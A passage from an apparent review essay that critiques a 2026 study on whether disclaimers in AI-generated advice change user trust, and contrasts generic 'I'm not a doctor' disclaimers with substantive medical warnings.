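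Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice about medicine, finance and AI. The paragraphs had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. One participant said that the disclaimer, which is meant to lower confidence, raised theirs because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

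Beyond that remark, the experiment shows little. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 from those who saw it in bold, so the question was not measuring the disclaimer's effect. Todkar also compares trust between subjects and between neutral and persuasive wording, but not between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer.

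Companies can also put the warning outside the answer. When OpenAI released versions of its models for healthcare developers in November 2026, it stated in the release notes that the models "do not replace professional medical judgment". That may help with liability, but a patient who uses an app built on those models is unlikely to read the notes.

None of these studies counted warnings with medical content, such as the advice that people with kidney problems should avoid ibuprofen, which matter more to patients than disclaimers do. Sharma and colleagues' figures would be the same whether a model that stopped saying "I'm not a doctor" gave more of these warnings or dropped them too.
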